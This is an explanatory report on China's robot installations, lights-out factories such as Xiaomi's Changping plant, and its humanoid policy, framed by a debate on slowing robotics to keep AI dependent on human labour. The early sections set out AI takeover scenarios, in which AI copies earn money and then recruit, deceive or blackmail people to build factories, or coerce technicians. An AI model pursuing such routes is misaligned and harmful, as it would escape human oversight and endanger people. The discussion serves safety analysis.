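# China's lights-out factories and humanoid robots, and whether a state could slow robotics for safety

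## Why slowing robots has been proposed as a safety measure

China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, runs some factories with almost nobody on the production floor, and treats humanoid robots as a national priority. Governments elsewhere mostly discuss this as a matter of jobs, trade and military strength. Some people who worry about advanced AI are concerned about losing its physical dependence on humans, who now build, power, repair and supply the hardware it runs on. Robots good enough to do that work would end this dependence. The proposal is to hold back robots, or certain kinds of robot, so that AI still needs people while researchers learn how to make it safe.

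### Terms

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine arm or similar manipulator that does manufacturing work. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, counts them. A humanoid robot has roughly human shape and reach so it can work in places built for people. A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a factory or part of one that runs for long periods with no workers on the production floor.

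Embodied AI, the usual term in Chinese policy, means AI that senses and acts through a physical body, including driverless cars and delivery drones as well as humanoids. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that government rules for industrial robots are not enough for such machines. One difficulty is that kitchens and hospital rooms lack the traffic laws and predictable geometry of streets. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that no factory test can predict what an AI model will do in such rooms with an object it has never encountered.

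### The argument from physical dependence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, set out most of the argument in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It starts from the point that chips need electricity, and that the power plants, lines and buildings they depend on decay without maintenance, which people currently provide. These workers are scarce. The US power and grid sector will need around 500,000 more workers by 2030, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026). Many of the jobs take three or four years to learn. In 2024, 45,000 people started energy apprenticeships, but closing the gap would take 65,000 a year.

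Expanding an AI population would take more than maintaining it. Running more copies on today's kind of hardware would require quartz from specialized mines, silicon wafers, lithography machines to etch the wafers into chips, and new data centers with new power sources. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* adds machine tools and dies, parts for the robots themselves, and roads and bridges to move it all. Nobody has worked out how many people this takes. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain the current AI population, and said she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the figure over time.

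A hostile AI system that killed everyone while power stations still needed human crews would shut itself down too. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a precondition of human extinction caused by AI. She considers AIs self-sufficient if they and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan that AI might keep people around "to keep the power stations running, but after that, maybe not".

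Robots are the most obvious way to pass Cotra's test, so slower progress in robotics would, other things equal, delay the date when an AI could do without people and leave more time to make AI safe beforehand. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, forecasts automated industry that builds more of itself. It warns that a faster expansion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on new physical infrastructure.

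How much time a slowdown could gain depends on how soon AIs could become self-sufficient, and the two debaters disagree widely about that. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes. He points to hands, which need fine touch as well as strength; to the cost of repairing a machine whose elbow motor fails after a week; and to the unwritten knowledge of the technicians who keep Taiwan's chip plants running. Cotra suspects that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, and brains are the part that AI companies are improving fastest.

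If Lee is right, the difficulty of working in the physical world will cause most of the delay, and a policy of restraint would add little. On Cotra's view, even a three-year delay would be a large part of the time remaining. But she also doubts that regulation would delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, since the companies have a strong incentive to automate their own supply chain. The worker shortage in the power sector illustrates this incentive. Employers already struggle to fill the jobs on which AI depends most, so they would readily buy robots that could do them.

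### Who has argued for slowing robotics

Very few people have proposed in print that robots be slowed for safety. Cotra offers a forecast and something to watch for, but neither she nor Lee proposes slowing robots in their debate. Davidson and Hadshar analyze growth. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson think that frontier AI models in humanoid bodies bring physical versions of the existential risks familiar from chatbots, and they call for safety research. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a note inviting funding applications in neglected areas of AI safety, comes closer. It describes current AI systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands", and its long list of research questions includes whether people could strengthen that reliance. According to the note, work on the strategic meaning of robotics is almost entirely absent.

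Two forum posts note the same lack of discussion. *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* reports a search that found "scarcely anything" on how much widespread robots would add to the danger from a superintelligence (ASI, an AI far more capable than any person). *Is it ethical to work on general purpose robots*, which expresses more fear of totalitarian government than of rogue AI, also remarks on how little the AI safety community has said about robotics.

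The plainest statement of the proposal is a reader's comment on an article in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI. The reader suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, partly to protect jobs and partly for safety: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them". Another reader thought it would be enough to require an on-site operator, who might run up to ten repair robots, and to forbid control over the internet. The first reader replied that inspectors can spot dexterous hands more easily than a hidden wireless link, but conceded that a ban would have a "huge economic cost". A third objected that this cost was the problem with the idea, and that work on giving AI acceptable goals would be cheaper. In the thread, Lee favored the milder step of not putting AI in charge of weapons and key infrastructure.

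Among institutions, RAND, an American policy research organization, has come closest to making a case for restraint. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry that a single software update could make millions of robots obey an enemy state or a rogue AI. They worry most about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous manipulation and enough onboard computing to run an AI with general human-level abilities. They suggest that governments might ban or closely regulate such robots in sensitive places, ban armed versions for all civilian use, and push designers toward specialized machines, since a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. They reject broad bans as neither desirable nor feasible in most settings.

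Most of the RAND remedies are meant to prevent hijacking and would do nothing to keep machines physically dependent on people. A robot that accepts software updates only by cable can still maintain a power station without human help. The preference for specialized machines does help with both problems. Lee expects robots bolted to a factory floor to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs, leaving a person to carry the parts and fix the breakdowns. He regards humanoids as the sign that robots will take over the remaining work too. Vermeer and colleagues also note that people can come to depend on robots. If robots have taken over the repair of infrastructure by the time someone uses them to attack it, too few trained people may be left to restore it.

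### Could an AI simply hire people?

The main objection is that an AI without a body has other ways to get physical work done. Holden Karnofsky developed this objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes only human-level ability and estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money through trading or research, then recruit people through honest promises, deception or blackmail. These people could rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the AIs cover to build factories and military equipment.

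Some of this is already happening. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, from February 2026, describes RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people for errands. It had more than 11,000 job ads at the time, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent that was helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. According to the company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, its trials include a laundromat managed by AI. The funding note on robotics also mentions people who came to believe that an AI system was sentient and tried, without pay, to carry out what they took to be its wishes.

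Lee replied in the same comment thread that working through people is slow and that people talk. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the plant is for. Skilled workers will realize what they are building, and some will report it. Building on a remote island would avoid the officials, but it would first require a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Karnofsky anticipates some of this in his essay. Property in a human ally's name looks like any other property, and AIs on a company's servers could appear to be hard at work for the company. He expects warning signs, but he points out that revolutions also give warnings and still tend to break out quickly.

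Both sides have a point, and which one prevails depends largely on how many people the AI would need. An AI could hardly conspire to secure the labor of tens of millions of miners, electricians and chip technicians against the will of their governments. If it needed only a few thousand people, Cotra says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" would become a serious part of the danger. An AI that holds all the expertise could also direct untrained workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee, though doubtful about robots, thinks this would be possible in principle a decade or more before robots could do everything. Davidson and Hadshar make AI-directed human labor the first stage of the industrial expansion they describe, and robot factories the second. Robots therefore matter well before they replace the last worker, because each job they take shrinks the group that an AI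 would have to pay, fool or threaten.

Even if the reply succeeds, AI's dependence on human workers protects people's lives better than it protects their authority. Power station crews already keep AI running as part of their ordinary work, without any machine persuading them to, and would presumably continue under a government that an AI had quietly come to control. The Planned Obsolescence post allows that AI systems might take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

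The other limit is that slowing robotics might not hold back a superintelligent AI for long. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page in the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, argues that such an AI would find a better tool than people for almost any job, including building power plants. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent systems would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months, for instance by converting car factories. Cotra adds that AI could bypass conventional robots by using tiny self-replicating machines partly based on biology. If any of them is right, a slowdown in robotics would protect people from AI of roughly human ability but do little against anything much stronger, so it would have to accompany work on AI itself.

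### Kinds of restraint

A state that wanted to act on the argument would have to choose between slowing all robotics, through taxes, quotas or a ban on dexterous machines, and limiting a few uses, such as chip plants without staff or robots that build robots. Katja Grace makes a similar distinction for AI as a whole in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She separates measures that aim simply to slow AI down from measures that halt a category of work until its developers can show that it is safe.

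Narrow restraint looks attractive because an AI would need the entire production chain to be self-sufficient. If people remain indispensable at one essential link, such as maintaining lithography machines, the AI still depends on them, however many robots weld car bodies. But relying on fewer links is less safe because fewer people hold them, and an AI might coerce or bribe a few thousand technicians in known locations. General restraint keeps more people in essential roles but costs far more.

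The state would also have to choose between unilateral restraint, in which it limits its own robotics with no promise that anyone else will, and joint restraint, in which two or more states limit robotics on condition that the others do so too. The reader who proposed the ban on dexterous robots wavered between the two, at first trusting that a country's "big and clunky" military robots could destroy any dexterous ones a rogue nation built, and later insisting that the rule would have to be enforceable worldwide. The physical dependence argument supports the later view, since an AI that could sustain itself with one country's robots would no longer need people anywhere. A state might still go first if it would lose little wealth or military power by slowing down, or if doing so would lead its rivals to slow down too.

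## China's robot installations and lights-out factories

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics' September 2026 summary of its yearly count. In 2024 they installed 295,000, or 54% of the total. Worldwide installations rose 11% in 2025, or by about 60,000, to 603,000 (Popa 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). China accounted for nearly all of that net growth, with 59,000 more installations than the year before. Increases elsewhere, including in the United States and India, only slightly exceeded declines in Japan and Europe.

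| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 449 |
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 132 |

The United States installs only about 6% of the world's new robots, so an American slowdown would barely change the global total unless other countries followed.

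China also has the most factory robots in operation, with 2,027,000 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). That is about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which has the second most. Adding the robots installed in 2025 gives at most 2.4 million of the 5 million worldwide, since factories may have scrapped some during the year.

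Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%. Their sales there rose 15%, but their share fell from 57% because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster, by 27%. Foreign suppliers provided the other 159,000 or so, four times as many robots as American factories installed from all suppliers.

Three industries installed more than 70% of the robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists 96,400 for electrical goods and electronics, 78,900 for cars, and 78,700 for metal and machinery. All three work mostly with hard parts of fixed shape. Installations in food and beverages fell 37%, after rising 86% the year before, and those in textiles fell 92%. Food and cloth are hard for robots to grip, though a few large orders can also change the figures sharply in markets this small.

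Popa reports that the federation forecasts growth in China of 5 to 10% a year through 2029, because the population is aging and factories are running short of workers. That would mean 430,000 to 520,000 new robots in 2029. The federation's members include robot makers, and its president is an executive at one, so its demand forecasts call for more caution than its counts.

### Robots per worker

For several years China also appeared to be ahead of most rich countries in robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world in 2023, with a density of 470, behind South Korea and Singapore and ahead of Germany, Japan and the United States. In April 2026 the federation published figures for 2024 in which China had a density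 of 166 and ranked 22nd. The figure fell because the count of workers had changed, even though the number of robots had risen.

The blogger ameliakmichael had already found the problem in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*. Dividing the federation's figure for China's stock in 2023, about 1.76 million robots, by the density of 470 per 10,000 gives a workforce of 37 million. The same calculation for the United States gives 12.9 million, which matches official employment data. China's 37 million is roughly the number of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a statistical category that dates from the planned economy and leaves out private companies, which now employ most factory workers. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024) gives the full count for manufacturing at the end of 2023 as 104.8 million people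 in companies and other legal entities and another 18.4 million in self-employed units.

Using a workforce of 105 million, the blogger calculated a density of 167 robots per 10,000 workers for 2023. The federation's new figure of 166 is similar partly by coincidence. It is for 2024, when China had over 2 million robots, and it implies a workforce of about 122 million, close to the census total including the self-employed. Excluding them, China's 2024 density would be about 193. Both 2024 figures are well below the American figure of 307 and less than half of Germany's.

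Both measures matter for a slowdown. The total number of robots is the better indicator of how much a country can produce, and China has by far the most. Density matters for physical dependence because it roughly indicates how much factory work people still do. China's 2 million robots work alongside more than 100 million people. But the density rose 17% in a year, and a national average can hide factories that have very few workers left.

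### How many factories run without people

No official count of lights-out factories seems to exist. The government grades "smart factories" instead. *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting the dark factories"), a report by Wu and Hong (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, gives more than 56,000 at the basic grade, over 9,000 at the advanced grade, over 500 at the grade of excellence, and 15 at the top. A factory can earn a grade for its use of data and automation while employing thousands of people, so these figures are a poor guide to how many sites are unstaffed.

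The two sites that Wu and Hong describe in most detail show how much the term covers. At Shenyang Machine Tool, driverless carts deliver metal workpieces at night to more than a dozen large machining centers, and robot arms clamp them in place. Workers used to load and unload the machines by hand, and each looked after two at most. The company has converted three workshops in this way and reports 50% higher productivity. An AI system watches important areas for open flames and people smoking, which suggests that people still go inside.

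The other site belongs to a mining subsidiary of the steelmaker Ansteel. Two big mills grind ore while robots inspect the equipment and sweep up, and staff run the whole process from a control room two kilometers away. The production floor has no people on it, which is close to the popular idea of a dark factory, but the plant still has operators. This makes it an ambiguous case for someone worried about physical dependence. The operators can stop the machines remotely, but because they work through screens and commands, an AI system could also take over their work without any robot hands.

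### Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping

The best-known Chinese example is Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing. Xiaomi announced it in 2020, after trying out a smaller plant that could make a million phones a year. Cheng (2020), in China Daily, described the coming factory as "completely-unmanned" and able to make more than 10 million phones a year. When production began in 2024, Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, made the narrower claim that "100% of the key processes are automated", as quoted by New Atlas. Xiaomi gives an automation rate of 81% for the whole factory.

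*Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) follows a phone through the plant. Machines first place tiny components on a circuit board. Robot arms carry the boards, up to 40 at a time, to testing equipment, and another robot adds cushioning and steel plates for strength. The board then goes into the body of the phone, which gets its back cover and passes checks for water resistance and appearance. The phone next goes through tests of its battery, antenna, camera, sound and display, and spends time in a chamber that holds more than 2,400 phones and simulates long use. Software monitors the process through tens of thousands of sensors and adjusts it as it runs. If the weather thickens the glue, for example, the software raises the pump pressure.

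At Xiaomi's phone factory, people load components into the first machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. They also clean camera lenses under a microscope, according to Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, a report for the technology site Notebookcheck. *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* (Zhakiyanova, 2026) adds that they carry out inspections and deal with anything that goes wrong. Schmidt reports that a 310-meter line with 220 staff makes 600 phones an hour, while a conventional line needed about 450 employees and 600 meters to make 300. If the figures are right, output per employee is about four times as high, but they come from Xiaomi, which invited Schmidt and banned photography inside.

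Nearly every report on the factory repeats that it makes a phone every six seconds. This is the interval between finished phones. Making each phone takes far longer, since production has over 200 steps and the phone then goes through the test chamber. Most reports also give a figure of 10 million phones a year, which is inconsistent with the first. A phone every six seconds is 600 an hour, or 5.3 million a year if the factory never stops.

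The advertised speed does not match the stated total of 10 million phones a year, whether it applies to the whole plant or to each line. Zhakiyanova gives 600 phones an hour for the plant, which would produce about half the stated total. Schmidt understood the rate as applying to each line. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory* says the factory has 11 phone lines, which at that speed would make almost 58 million phones a year, nearly six times the stated total. Yicai Global also reports up to 30,000 phones a day, which agrees with 10 million a year. Spread over 11 lines, that is about 114 phones an hour on each, less than a fifth of the advertised speed.

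Most likely, 600 phones an hour is one line's maximum rate, and the lines either stand idle much of the time or are not all complete phone lines. Two lines running at full speed for 95% of the year could make 10 million phones. Xiaomi gave that number as the factory's annual capacity in a stock exchange filing, though some journalists have since reported it as output. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* gives a "real production rate" of one phone every 3.15 seconds, but dividing the seconds in a year by 10 million gives the same figure, so it is not an independent check.

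The number of workers is also unclear. If 220 people staff the entire plant, it comes fairly close to what Xiaomi promised in 2020, though even that is far from "completely-unmanned". If each of the 11 lines has 220 people, the plant employs about 2,400. The larger figure seems more plausible, because Schmidt's comparison with 450 people on a conventional line only makes sense if the 220 also work on one line, but it is right only if every line has a full crew.

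Some of these people have work because the machines make mistakes. In *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (2025), a Xiaomi marketing director tells Chiang that 99% of the phones come out without defects, compared with an industry standard of 98%. At 10 million phones a year, the remaining 1% would be 100,000 phones to repair or scrap.

### Before and after in other plants

Before Xiaomi's plant, Changying Precision Technology, which makes phone parts in the southern city of Dongguan, became known in 2015 as the city's first "unmanned factory". Boing Boing's *"Unmanned factory" replaces 600 humans with robots* (2015) quotes an account from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily but warns that it might not be entirely true. According to that account, 60 robot arms on ten lines polished phone modules day and night. The process had needed 650 workers a few months earlier and now needed 60,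 with three watching over each line. The company planned to cut that number to 20.

IEEE Spectrum reported that the share of defective modules had fallen from over 25% to under 5%, and that monthly output per person had risen from 8,000 modules to 21,000. The headcount and output figures may cover different groups of workers, because together they imply that production fell by about three quarters. At 8,000 modules each, 650 people would make 5.2 million a month, while 60 people at 21,000 each would make less than 1.3 million. A defect rate of over 25% suggests that the old process worked poorly, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing it rather than from the robots.

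A newer case is the Zhuhai factory of Gree, which makes air conditioners. A 480-meter assembly line for outdoor units there now runs with 20 people, down from more than 70, according to Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026). Gree puts the automation rate at 80%, almost the same as Xiaomi's, but it has one worker for every 24 meters of line, compared with one for every 1.5 meters at Xiaomi. An automation rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people a factory needs. Assembling a phone involves more small, delicate steps than assembling an outdoor unit, which may explain much of the difference in staffing.

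Gree's competitor TCL makes stronger claims. Xinhua describes three "lights-out" factories at TCL's new site in Guangzhou, where an air conditioner leaves an unmanned assembly line every seven seconds. One line at that pace could make 4.5 million a year, which is at least compatible with the 4 million or so that TCL expects to produce in 2026. The figures for Xiaomi's own air-conditioner plant in Wuhan don't match. Jiemian's *Xiaomi's Wuhan smart appliance factory begins production after 14-month build* gives a rate of one unit every 6.5 seconds, or 4.9 million a year, but a peak capacity of 7 million. As at Changping, the companies seem to quote the speed of a line alongside the capacity of a plant.

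All these figures come from companies, state media or both, and both have reasons to make Chinese factories look advanced. It is still hard to doubt that Chinese factories are automating. Gree's staff cut of about 70% on one line is large but not extraordinary, and it fits with the hundreds of thousands of robots that Chinese factories buy each year. The evidence for whole factories without people is much weaker. TCL's assembly line may well be unmanned, but a line is only part of a factory, and someone has to supply and repair it.

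### The work that still needs people

Unstaffed production began outside China. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has run parts of its factories near Mount Fuji without workers since 2001. Robots there built about 50 other robots in 24 hours and could run unattended for up to 30 days before people had to return. Some narrow forms of restraint would forbid robots that build robots, but such a ban would come a quarter of a century after the first examples. FANUC had favorable conditions, since it machined and assembled its own standard products, mostly from metal, on equipment it knew well.

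Tesla tried to assemble the Model 3 almost entirely by machine at its factory in Fremont, California, but the machines delayed production. One robot was supposed to lay fiberglass mats on battery packs, but it kept failing to pick up the soft material. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told investors in 2018 that Tesla had removed the robot after finding that the mats were unnecessary. The company also removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and put more people on the line. Musk wrote that April that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation a mistake.

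Both cases help to explain the pattern in China. The emptiest production floors are those where machines cut metal or grind ore, repeating the same operation on hard material for weeks. Assembly floors have more people because the work involves many different parts, some of them soft or fragile, and because the product changes. Xiaomi says it can convert a line to a new phone in ten hours, down from a week. This is a big improvement, but a phone factory that had to make something quite different would still need new equipment and people to design and install it.

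When something goes wrong at Changping, the system sounds an alarm and technicians step in. According to SlashGear, robots there cannot yet do supervision or maintenance. Automation tends to add to this work because machines break, and the production line that Xiaomi showed to Schmidt has about 4,000 of them. The work left to people at Changping is much what Lee predicted for factories with fixed robots, although 81% is still some way short of his figure. Makers of humanoid robots hope their robots will take over these jobs.

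Robots can do more assembly work now than they could at the time of Tesla's retreat. In 2025 TCL introduced a robot at its television factory in Huizhou that connects the signal and interface ports on each set, a fiddly job people used to do by hand. Zhang (2026), in *Inside China's factories, computing power is reshaping manufacturing*, reports that the robot uses 3D vision and AI, and that 99.8% of the products have passed inspection since it arrived. With better vision and software, robots will probably take over more assembly jobs of this kind. Maintenance is harder to automate because each breakdown is different and the technician may have to take a machine apart to find the cause, so a factory that has automated everything else would still need a small repair crew.

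## China's humanoid robot policy since 2023

The Chinese government hopes that humanoid robots will take over some of the repair work that keeps people in automated factories. In November 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which writes China's robotics policy, issued its *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots*. It wanted humanoids to learn factory jobs including maintenance, assembly, moving materials and inspection. MIIT expected humanoids to be as disruptive as computers, smartphones and electric cars, and called them a new arena of technological competition.

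### The 2023 guidelines

MIIT wanted China to have a basic innovation system for humanoids by 2025, along with a secure supply of core parts and batch production of robots that met an advanced international standard. Companies would demonstrate the robots in hazardous work, manufacturing and services such as healthcare. The ministry also hoped for two or three companies with global influence, two or three industrial clusters, and some effective ways to govern the technology. Its goals for 2027 are vaguer and include a reliable supply chain, large-scale production, and robots deeply integrated into the real economy. MIIT set no target for the number of robots.

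The guidelines divide the engineering into parts named after the human body. The "brain" is a large AI model that perceives the surroundings, decides what to do and interacts with people. The "cerebellum" controls movement, using a library of algorithms that engineers develop partly in simulation. The "limbs" are the arms, dexterous hands and legs, and a related group of tasks covers the skeleton, sensors and power supply. Ajeya Cotra suspects that the first part, the brain, holds robots back more than their bodies do.

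MIIT's priority uses fall into three groups. The first is dangerous work, including rescue, handling explosives and guarding important sites, for which MIIT wanted robots that could cross rough ground and make decisions. The second is manufacturing, where it prioritized electronics and cars and called for demonstration production lines and factories. The third covers healthcare, housework, companionship, farming and deliveries.

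MIIT's nine-page document has one paragraph on safety. MIIT wanted robots that would not harm people or the environment, better protection of networks and data, and risk assessments of the machines, their main parts, their software and their algorithms. It left ethical standards for later. These are the usual concerns of product safety and cybersecurity. The document doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control or limit humanoids' capabilities. MIIT also listed maintenance as a job for robots, so it did not treat reliance on human labor as worth keeping.

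### Which goals China has met

China easily met its 2025 production goal. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide that year, most of them Chinese (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most (Fortune, 2026). Both Chinese companies have global influence, and a third, UBTech, is close behind.

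The goal for core parts also looks largely met. China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers now provide more than 90% of the key parts in humanoids, though this percentage does not measure how hard the remaining imports would be to replace. MIIT did not define a cluster, so whether China has its two or three depends on the definition used.

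Progress on the "brain" was slower. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Drafting Note* for its 2025–2027 plan for embodied AI said the industry was not yet commercial, its algorithms were unsettled, and its robots were expensive to build and hard to sell. Training data was scarce and hard to collect, and simulators did not reproduce real physics well enough. Governance was also behind schedule. MIIT had set 2025 as the target for having a way to govern the technology, but officials were still writing basic technical rules that year. The first national standards for humanoids were approved for development only in April 2025 (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development*, 2025).

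### From national plans to city budgets

The guidelines followed a 2021 plan for the whole robotics industry and the "Robot+" plan of January 2023, which promoted the use of robots across the economy. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Robot Industry Action Plan (2023–2025)*, a draft for carrying out both national plans, had already listed humanoids first among the products to develop, ahead of medical and logistics robots.

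The order of priorities has hardly changed since, but the field now appears in higher-level policy documents. In January 2024, MIIT and other central bodies listed humanoids as a target product in their *Implementation Opinions on Promoting Innovation and Development of Future Industries*, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The government's annual work report mentioned embodied AI in March 2025. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 now includes humanoids among the technologies the Communist Party wants to advance, as Fortune notes.

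In August 2023, MIIT opened a contest that illustrates how a national priority gets funded. Its notice, *On Organizing the 2023 Future Industries* task competition (2023), listed engineering tasks in four fields, one of them humanoids. MIIT would choose up to five entrants for each task and give them two years to finish it. An outside body would then test the results, and up to three entrants would win. The ministry told the organizations that nominated entrants to support them with funds, resources and favorable policies. Much of the cost therefore falls on bodies other than the ministry, including local governments, which the 2023 guidelines also encouraged to design their own measures.

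Cities have set ambitious targets. Dongguan, the southern city with the "unmanned" phone-parts factory of 2015, wants its robot cluster to have more than 1,000 companies and revenue above 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) by 2027, according to the Dongguan Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan* for intelligent robots (2025). It also plans to publish at least 50 model uses of the robots. Shanghai wants to become a globally influential center for embodied AI (Shanghai Municipality, 2025). With so many cities pursuing the same industry, some will probably duplicate each other's investments. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has warned of a bubble.

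The central government also has investment funds. In 2023 MIIT proposed using a national fund for upgrading manufacturing to attract private money, and helping leading companies sell shares. Unitree has since listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, in an offering that China Money Network expected to raise 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million). The state export insurer covers one of AgiBot's projects abroad. This support reduces risk for investors and exporters but doesn't by itself create customers.

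The guidelines set no quota for public purchases. To encourage demand, MIIT proposed to publish lists of suitable uses and recommended products, and to introduce robot makers to factories that might need them. In June 2026 several ministries went further with a program to train humanoids in real workplaces. The program gives makers access to sites they could not easily enter on their own, and lets their robots practice there, which the makers need almost as much as they need buyers.

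### Training centers and standards

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no similar store of recorded hand movements exists. A person therefore has to steer a robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings so the robot can do the task itself, as a robotics expert explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Training centers do this with many robots and operators. Beijing's planners treat such data as infrastructure for the whole industry to share. The centers also buy robots. Leju Robotics, a smaller maker, has supplied several centers, and UBTech has orders from others.

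Simulation may reduce the need for this labor. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), from AgiBot's research group, released more than 10,000 hours of artificial training data covering over 200 tasks. Models trained on the data could control real robots without further training, and the paper concludes that artificial data can effectively replace real data under controlled conditions. Busy factories are much less controlled than laboratories, so the centers are unlikely to close soon.

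Standards are meant to make different companies' parts and tests compatible. A draft plan calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to CTILS's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*. The plan includes a common method for grading what humanoids can do and a unique identifier for each robot. Both would help buyers compare products. They would also help any government that later wanted to count or restrict capable humanoids, although the drafters aim to get more robots into use.

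### How many humanoids China makes

Estimates of world humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC, also a market research firm, counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The highest estimate comes from an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, which reported that China alone shipped more than 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

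The committee's number is hard to believe unless it includes machines that the others leave out. Its six-month total is higher than Counterpoint's nine-month total. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 16,700 robots. The committee's total would then leave more than 23,000 for the smaller Chinese makers, but Counterpoint found only about 5,000 from all other companies in the world. Liao (2026) notes in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the committee did not disclose its method. Some makers sell two-armed robots on wheels, and the counts may treat these differently.

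Estimates of China's share agree much more closely, ranging from 95 to 97%. When MIIT issued its guidelines, MERICS, a German institute that studies China, predicted a decade of intense competition among Chinese, Japanese and American companies in *Humanoid robots + China's charm offensive towards foreign firms + 5G*. The competition so far has been among Chinese companies, at least in numbers of robots.

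| | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 5,511 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,079 (full-size models sold) | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| World | 13,000 to 17,000 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

The 2026 figures in the table are Counterpoint's. Those for the third quarter are calculated from the market shares in Infox.ru's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Exceed 38,000* (2026). The 2025 figures for Unitree and UBTech come from the companies' filings. AgiBot says it had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, which is consistent with the roughly 19,500 shipments in the table.

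Growth has exceeded some forecasts. According to Fortune, Morgan Stanley expected China to sell around 28,000 humanoids in 2026. If China kept its share of about 95% of global shipments, its makers had shipped about 36,000 by the end of September. UBTech's quarterly shipments rose to about six times their first-half average, while AgiBot's fell slightly.

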